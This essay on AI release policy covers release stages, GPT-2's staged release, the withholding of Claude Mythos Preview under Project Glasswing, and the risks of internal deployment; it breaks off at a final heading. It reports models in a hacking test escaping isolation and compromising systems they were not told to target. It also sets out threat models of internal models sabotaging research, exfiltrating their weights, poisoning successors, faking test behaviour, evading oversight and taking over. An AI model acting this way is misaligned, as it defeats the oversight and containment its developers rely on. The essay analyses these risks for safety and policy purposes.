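# Withholding Advanced AI Systems from the Public, and the Case for Open Access to AI Research

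## What can a developer withhold, and from whom?

AI companies decide who may use each model they train and how much to publish about it. Some release the model for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own computers and sell access. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, also work with models that no outside customer can buy.

People who worry about where AI is going disagree widely about openness. Some think the only safe course is not to build superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field. Others would build advanced systems but keep them from the public. Others want the research, the findings and sometimes the models themselves open to everyone.

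The dispute is hard to follow because the word "release" covers several decisions that a developer can make separately. A company can train a model and never use it, or use it for years without selling it. It can sell access without handing over the model's files. It can also publish a proof that a model found while keeping the model private.

### From training to open weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts while training the model on text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model and change it. Who holds the weights therefore matters separately from who can put questions to the model, though both are important.

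Solaiman (2023), of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, sorted the ways of releasing a model into six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Both papers start from a finished model and focus on what access outsiders get. That starting point is somewhat late for the dispute over withholding, because a powerful model can do harm before any outsider has access to it.

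A developer first decides whether to train the model. Training gives nobody outside the company access, but it creates weights that can be stolen. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025), published by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that training is much less reversible than the steps that follow it. If a company stops using a model or takes it off the market, the risks from that use stop, but the weights stay on its servers, where a thief can still take them unless security is strong. Deleting the weights would prevent later theft, but it would not recover a copy that had already leaked, and the engineers would still know how to train the model again. A developer that wants to withhold a model at this first stage therefore has to delay training it or not train it at all. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training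 of a recent model to allow for more security, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, for the news site Axios.

Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model in its work, including its research on new models. Employees gain access, and so do the AI agents they run on the company's systems. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot take back what the model has already done, such as code that now runs in its products or ideas that went into a successor. METR worried about misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm (here, an employee with ideological or practical reasons), and about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A misaligned agent might, for example, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a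 separate stage. Its precautions centre on sealed-off test environments during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and on misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment.

A limited release gives the model only to chosen outsiders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These outsiders may be customers or inspectors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes rules on what these groups may publish and when. A developer can end such access at any time, although the outsiders keep what they have learned. It can also give more people access as evidence comes in, which is called a staged release.

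When a developer releases a model to the public through a product or an application programming interface (API), anyone can use the model, but the developer keeps the weights. An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the developer's computers and receive answers. Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for arrangements of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises their attraction, which is that the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. The developer can also add safeguards against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out those it fails to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past such safeguards about half the time.

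A developer that discovers such a hole can patch it or shut the service down, so this sort of public release is mostly reversible. Neither step undoes harm that users have already done. Closing the interface also doesn't prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, by a competitor that has already saved enough answers. The competitor can still use them to give its own model part of the withdrawn model's ability.

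Publishing a model's weights gives everyone permanent access to it, because the developer can't recall them. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a customer service assistant, but it can also remove the safeguards. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, a think-tank paper, copies spread quickly after a release and removing the safeguards takes little expertise or money; Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed all of them. Seger and colleagues distinguish models whose weights anyone can download from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the source code, training data and documentation, which they can't recall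 either.

Training a model and publishing its weights are hard to reverse, but everything in between is closer to a service that the company can stop. Decisions therefore do not become steadily harder to reverse as access widens.

### What a developer can publish without the model

A company that withholds its model can still publish a lot of information about it, but some of that information is far more sensitive than the rest.

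Training methods are among the more sensitive things a developer can withhold. They include how the developer chose its data, designed the network and set up the rewards. A rival that learns good methods can build a comparable model without access to the original, and companies guard this knowledge closely. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

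Developers share safety research more readily, since much of it helps other people avoid accidents. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) gives guidelines for the structured safety documents that OpenAI wants required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for rewards. Other developers can adopt the guidelines without access to OpenAI's model weights.

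Outsiders can learn a lot from test results about models they will never use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR used the figures to show, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They had to take the figures on trust, because OpenAI had measured the loss on a sample of its own code.

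Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

Anyone who runs similar tests can learn from an incident report without having the models involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

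Models also produce results of their own. After working with an unreleased research version of Claude, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. A competent reader can check a proof without knowing anything about the model behind it, which is an advantage over a test score.

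A developer can delay a paper or black out parts of it, but it cannot take back any of these findings once people have read them, just as it cannot take back open weights once it has released them.

### From a promise of openness to models kept in-house

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that it was a non-profit company whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but they did not promise in the announcement to release the weights of finished models. In its Charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI said that it still published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the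 future. It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI was thus already distinguishing between kinds of research, and within a year it also held back the weights of a model, GPT-2.

Wide access remains OpenAI's declared aim. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that the company wants truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, because the alternative is a handful of companies controlling superintelligence. He added that there may be periods when OpenAI has to trade some of the empowerment that wide access gives people for more resilience against the risks.

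As of December 2026, the public does not have the strongest models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The charts include three internal models, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists their scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, the internal model of November, which Anthropic already uses in its own work, scores 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scores 179.4. This gap of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two successive public models. In August the gap between internal and public models was only 1.2 points, with an internal model at 175.8 and Fable 5.1 at 174.6. These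 figures suggest that the gap is widening, but two comparisons on one company's index are thin evidence of a trend.

OpenAI's position looks similar, although outsiders know less about it. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship public model. 凤凰网 gives no index score for the unreleased model, because Anthropic did not have one. The people who spoke to Mills called both companies' unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees doubt that anyone can release them safely. Some think one solution is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products for business, science or mathematics that use them.

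### Three positions

On the first view, nobody should train a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control one. Withholding it from customers would come too late, since the system could act against its makers or be stolen before release.

People who favour building advanced AI systems without releasing them think these systems can do great good in science, medicine and defence against hackers, and that much of the danger comes from who uses them. They want a careful developer to run the strongest models itself, or share them with a few vetted users, so that the world can benefit from the results without criminals getting access to the models.

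Supporters of open research argue that outsiders can check safety claims, fix weaknesses and share in the benefits only if developers publish what they know. They believe secrecy leaves a few companies with enormous power and most of the evidence about how they use it. Some supporters want developers to publish model weights as well.

The first position is about which systems to train and the third is about who may know what, so a person can hold both. METR came close to doing so in 2025, when it urged developers to avoid training models that their precautions cannot safely handle and to disclose their safety policies and their models' dangerous capabilities, even for models they never release. Pachocki's loss figures served a similar purpose. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until it could understand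 and monitor its models well enough.

The two positions are harder to combine when it comes to training methods, because publishing those in full would help other people build the system that the first position rules out. Anyone who holds both must decide whether "open research" includes these methods or only safety work, test results and incident reports. METR did not ask for everything at once, and compared the problem to software security, where someone who finds a dangerous flaw can disclose it responsibly without announcing it the same day.

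## When does keeping a model from the public reduce risk?

A developer that withholds a model from the public can hope to keep it from criminals, give defenders time to prepare for it, and prevent rival developers from copying it or using it in their own research. Whether this works depends partly on conditions the developer can't control, such as when somebody else will train a similar model or how quickly a hospital updates its software.

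### Attackers, defenders and rivals

The problem with attackers is clearest in computer security. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker repair it or help a criminal break into computers that run the browser. This ability is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and attack. A developer that sells access to everyone has to tell defenders from attackers by what they type, and a criminal can easily describe an attack as a security test.

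If safeguards could reliably distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, the developer could release the model and block the harmful ones. Denying access therefore makes most sense when safeguards are weak, and only if criminals don't already have something nearly as good. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This risk can be small even for a very capable model if a similar one is on sale elsewhere. The developer also has to protect the weights from theft.

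People who support withholding a model to gain time accept that attackers will eventually have the same abilities. They want defenders to have them first and use the interval to prepare. A developer can help by giving the model to the people who maintain important software. This works only if the threat is one people can prepare for, the chosen defenders act before a rival model appears, and their fixes reach the people at risk.

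Rivals can learn from a public model through distillation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. It warned that a developer who copied Fable 5's abilities this way could release them without suitable safeguards.

A rival can also use a public model for its own research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough measure of how much that might help. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI, and the average answer was about four times. The company estimated that its research as a whole sped up less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A rival with decent models of its own would presumably gain less than this from access to Mythos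 Preview.

A developer that withholds a model goes on using it, so withholding slows the companies behind the leader but not the leader itself. That reduces risk if the leader is more careful than those companies, though most leaders will believe they are. Announcing the model also gives away part of the lead, because publishing impressive test scores shows competitors that the problem can be solved. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written for the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued that showing this is usually the hard part of a new technology.

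### A head start in numbers

An example with illustrative numbers can show how long a head start has to be. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and at first only defenders have it. They write fixes for 200 flaws a week. Later, a rival finishes an equally capable model, and attackers get to use it.

A fix protects people only after they install it. If attackers get the ability in week 26 and users take 8 weeks to install each fix, then only the fixes from the first 18 weeks arrive in time. That makes 18 × 200, or 3,600 flaws. In general:

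flaws closed in time = weekly fixes × (rivals' delay − installation delay)

The result can't exceed 10,000, and it is zero whenever users take at least as long to install a fix as rivals take to catch up.

| Rivals catch up after | Closed if users install in 2 weeks | Closed if users install in 8 weeks | Closed if users install in 26 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 weeks | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 weeks | 4,800 | 3,600 | 0 |
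| 52 weeks | 10,000 | 8,800 | 5,200 |

Until the stock of flaws runs out, cutting a week from the installation delay helps defenders exactly as much as gaining a week on rivals, and defenders have much more control over installation. A zero in the table means that every flaw is still open on the day attackers get the model. The head start still helps in that case, because fixes that defenders have already written will reach users sooner.

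How many flaws defenders can fix each week matters just as much. If they fixed only 20 a week and installation took two weeks, a 26-week lead would let them close 480 flaws, less than 5% of the total.

Different users also belong in different columns of the table. Users of a browser that updates itself may belong in the first. Medical devices and industrial control systems are updated on cycles of quarters or years, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A half-year lead might therefore do nothing to protect a hospital.

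The example assumes that everyone knows when rivals catch up. Suppose instead that an intelligence service secretly gains the same ability in week 8, and the developer, unaware of this, keeps its model private until week 26. For 18 weeks, a serious attacker has the ability and every defender outside the chosen group lacks it, so withholding the model leaves those defenders worse off during that time.

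### GPT-2 and the fear of automated propaganda

In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release its trained language model, GPT-2, because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

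OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with 124 million weights in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Synced (2019), a technology news site, covered the final release on 5 November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI switched to this "staged release" in May, after initially withholding the model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected within weeks to how OpenAI had handled the matter, though it did not insist that withholding the model was wrong. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists, who wrote alarming headlines, while academics could not examine it. EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and asked it to give academic researchers the full model.

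EFF's best objection was to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Nobody could repair GPT-2's potential for fake news this way. There was no manufacturer to notify and no date after which publication would be safe. The public had to learn to cope with machine-written text, and EFF thought secrecy would hinder that. This objection weakens the head-start argument, because extra time is much less useful when nobody knows what to do with it.

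Howard was more torn about whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He estimated that an organisation could rent enough computing power to train a copy of GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and he approved of giving people that extra time. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power trying to sway an election, which could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might build defences could not.

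His cost estimate held up well. Two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to copy the full-size model using an estimated $50,000 of free cloud computing from Google, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. They had to rebuild the training data, which OpenAI had not published. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced the copy and released its weights in *OpenGPT-2*, after OpenAI's August release but while the full-size original was still private. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their substitute dataset was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month.

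They were not the first to replicate GPT-2, but they were unusually willing to publish. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own. The delay therefore depended partly on other groups choosing not to publish, and one group with a modest budget was able to end it.

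OpenAI used the time mainly for research. It shared the full model with four institutions under a legal agreement, which partly met EFF's request. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. After nine months, OpenAI understood the danger better but had not found a strong defence.

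With the November release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated people could copy such models anyway. The fear may have been excessive from the start, the smaller versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused them without anyone noticing, which is plausible given how hard the text was to detect. The finding is consistent with all three, so it doesn't show whether the delay prevented anything.

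### Claude Mythos Preview

The head-start argument fits Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public much better. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Unlike fake news, a software flaw usually has someone who can fix it.

Internal use of a model has dangers too, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems before giving employees an early version on 24 February 2026. This was its first such review before an internal launch. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

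Anthropic used its own discretion in deciding not to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, would not have prevented a general release. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It treated hacking separately.

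Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview came from the hacking tests. In CyberGym, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. It also solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, an older test that had become too easy to be informative. Outside the tests, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

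In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any tasks at this level before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial system. Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

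In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Within weeks, a rival had matched at least that earlier version on this test.

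Anthropic shared the model through a limited release called Project Glasswing. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

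The partners were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because defenders often need to do things that look like attacks. Its main safeguard was its choice of partners. One of them was Google, which also trains frontier models, so keeping the model away from rivals was not Anthropic's overriding aim. Anthropic relied on contract terms to keep Google from using the model for other purposes.

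### What defenders had fixed when Fable 5 came out

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of similar ability with additional safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). That was nine weeks after the April announcement and 15 weeks after employees first got Mythos Preview.

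There is no full public count of the flaws the partners had fixed by then. The best evidence is Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the only organisation for which Anthropic reported how many had been fixed. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, but Anthropic did not say how many of them had been fixed.

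Repairs went slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers, who had patched 97 that it knew of, according to dashboard figures reproduced by the security project Openwall (2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported.

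Anthropic offered three reasons for the low numbers. Many reports were recent, and the company normally allows 90 days before it publishes details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. And many maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Outsiders were less patient. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The next day, Garrity wrote for the security company VulnCheck, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that Anthropic's public list of individual flaws still showed only 27 fixes and had not changed since May. The May figures therefore appear to be the last public ones before Fable 5 came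 out. Garrity estimated that, at its existing pace, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to pass its whole backlog to maintainers.

The number of flaws also needs some discounting. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' where both were available. Claude had rated 91.5% of those flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

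When Anthropic released Fable 5, it did not claim that defenders had finished their work. On 2 June it had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, which gave them at most a week before the public launch. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had yet to develop the safeguards that a general release would need. Seven days later it judged its safeguards robust enough, though most of the reported flaws in open-source software remained unfixed as far as anyone could tell.

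Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag one about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, for Glasswing partners. A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both models.

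If the classifiers work, defenders' head start continued after 9 June, because the model the public received won't help much with hacking. Anthropic's later figures are therefore relevant too. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629. These totals include flaws found by other Claude models, and a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, whether or not users have installed it.

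Between the two counts, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149 a week. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Even in a full year, maintainers would patch only about 1,200 flaws at this pace, and outside firms had already confirmed more than 6,000 by November. For open-source software, at least, the bottleneck is now the maintainers' time, so a longer wait for release would do little good unless somebody helps them work faster.

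### Comparing with a release that did not happen

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. Criminals might have launched a wave of attacks, or far more defenders might have used it to repair their own software. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, provides limited evidence for the second possibility. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. That is far more than the 97 repairs in open-source projects, although Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 were.

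Sceptics compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which matched it on several hacking tests and launched without a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the top. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, and put the version that Glasswing partners received about seven months ahead of the trend, though the uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

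Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing had also brought a great deal of new money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, after its maintainers had already used several other AI tools.

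This difference favours withholding, because an attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it, while a defender can often repair it without building an attack. If Mythos Preview's main advantage was in exploiting flaws, keeping it private withheld a lot from attackers and less from the excluded defenders, who could search with public models. But this also makes Glasswing look less essential, since its partners might have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview. The model did save them some work, because it produced fewer false alarms and could test whether a flaw was really dangerous.

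Defenders outside Glasswing were certainly finding some of these flaws. Garrity counted 18 on Anthropic's list that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The early patches helped users of that software, but they also suggest that an attacker with other tools could find some of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue.

The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore rests more on the tests than on later events. The tests showed an ability that criminals would want, and in April Anthropic did not trust its safeguards to stop criminals from using it. That was a reasonable basis for a short delay. The tests don't show how many attacks the delay prevented, but Anthropic may hold some of the best evidence on this. Since June it has stored all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it detect attacks. A published count of the serious hacking attempts that Fable 5's classifiers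 stopped would at least show how many people were trying.

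## Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced that it would not sell the model to everyone. A withheld model can still do harm, because its developer often uses it for the company's most sensitive work.

### Why tests before release come too late

In January 2025, many companies' safety policies centred on testing models just before public release. METR argued that such tests come too late for some of the worst dangers. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. A badly designed car hurts few people while it sits in the factory, so the maker can crash-test it at any time before the first sale. METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which call for strict security long before there is a product to sell.

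A company might train a model in January, give it to employees in February, and test it in May for a release in June. A thief who copies the weights in March keeps them, whatever the company learns in May. An employee can misuse the model from February. A misaligned model could sabotage research or win over human supporters from then on, and it could misbehave even earlier, during training. The tests in May can still protect the public from customers who would misuse the model, which is why METR wanted companies to keep testing before release.

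In this example, the company would have to secure its servers before January and test the model for dangerous abilities before February. METR called testing before widespread internal use a minimum. It also wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, monitor how employees and AI agents use it, and protect whistleblowers much better. Employees may be the only people who can tell the public that a company is breaking its own rules.

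The drawback of testing earlier is that the company knows less about the model at that point. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, suggested that developers may discover many of a model's abilities only by using it. The report also gave reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, and a company that uses a model only internally has no customers to lose if the model misbehaves.

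An internal agent may also have much more access than a customer's chatbot. It needs computing power and the company's code to do AI research, and it may have permission to change the systems that train or monitor its successors. Stix and colleagues stressed that almost no public evidence existed in 2025 about what companies allowed.

### How an internal model shapes its successors

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, presents a further argument as a two-step cycle. First, a company uses a new model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor to the public. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

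The disaster in this story follows a release, but the successor got its aims in the first step, while the earlier model was doing the research. If that model was misaligned, or secretly loyal to a few people, its successor may be too. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be testing a system clever enough to pass the tests on purpose, whatever its aims.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions poisoning a successor's training data and manipulating safety research among the ways a model could pass on its aims. The model may not need to plan this from the start. Stix and colleagues imagine a system assigned to improve AI research. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and whenever it quietly works around one, it gets better results and its developers trust it with more.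 It gradually learns to avoid oversight, and then it trains the next system.

A company might hope to notice the danger and never release the successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is unlikely to work, because the AI could fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful. One reader objected that a takeover from inside the company is much more likely than one after a release. The author accepts that a takeover from inside is possible, but thinks it would require a more capable AI. If the reader is right, the case for concentrating on internal use is even stronger.

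The argument depends on internal models doing enough of the research to shape what comes next. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview sped up research less than twofold, which is well short of a model running the research by itself, so in April 2026 the argument was still partly a forecast. But Anthropic's internal models have become considerably stronger since then, and a company that waits for full automation before it takes precautions will be too late.

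### Why the gap can widen on its own

Even a modest speed-up can affect the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Stix and colleagues give a worked example based on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year. Suppose a company's internal AI raises that to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, that the company then needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by

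9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½.

The company makes a year's progress in six months.

Suppose the company always releases its models six months after it starts using them. At the old pace, its internal methods would be about 1.7 times (roughly the square root of 3) as efficient as the methods behind its public model. At the new pace, they would be 3 times as efficient. A company can therefore become less open without changing its release policy, because the same delay leaves a much larger gap.

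The example leaves out the limits on computing power that hold back real research, and it assumes a constant speed-up. Stix and colleagues think the speed-up might grow, because each new system could accelerate the work further.

### What a wide gap costs

*Beware delaying public deployment* gives two main reasons to worry about a wide gap between internal and public models. Society has less chance to understand the technology and react to it, and a few people hold abilities that nobody else has. The public also loses useful applications, including help with safety research outside the companies.

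METR gave a simple example of the first problem. Some image models can produce photorealistic pictures of almost any scene. People who know this can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, but somebody with private access to such a model can easily fool those who don't. The same could happen with more dangerous abilities, and governments might be as unprepared as everyone else.

Outsiders might not notice that a gap has opened. Until now they could follow AI progress by trying public models, and guess at future progress from data centre construction. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could improve its AI very quickly through better software alone, on computers it already owns. Outsiders would then learn little from either sign.

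The second problem is that a small group could use an unreleased system to seize power. Stix and colleagues describe a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the newest system. They might begin with ordinary company business and gradually start using the system for their own ends, such as political persuasion or hacking. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. A group that could give most of the work to AI would need far fewer people. This scenario is speculative and requires AI that beats top human experts at several strategic skills, but the group could carry out much of the plan without releasing anything.

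*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, since only a few chosen organisations learn what the model can do. This seems too pessimistic about public knowledge. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview in April, so even people without access to the model could find out that it was unusually good at hacking. Publishing test results does much less to prevent a concentration of power, because people who read about a model still can't use it.

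### The case for delaying release anyway

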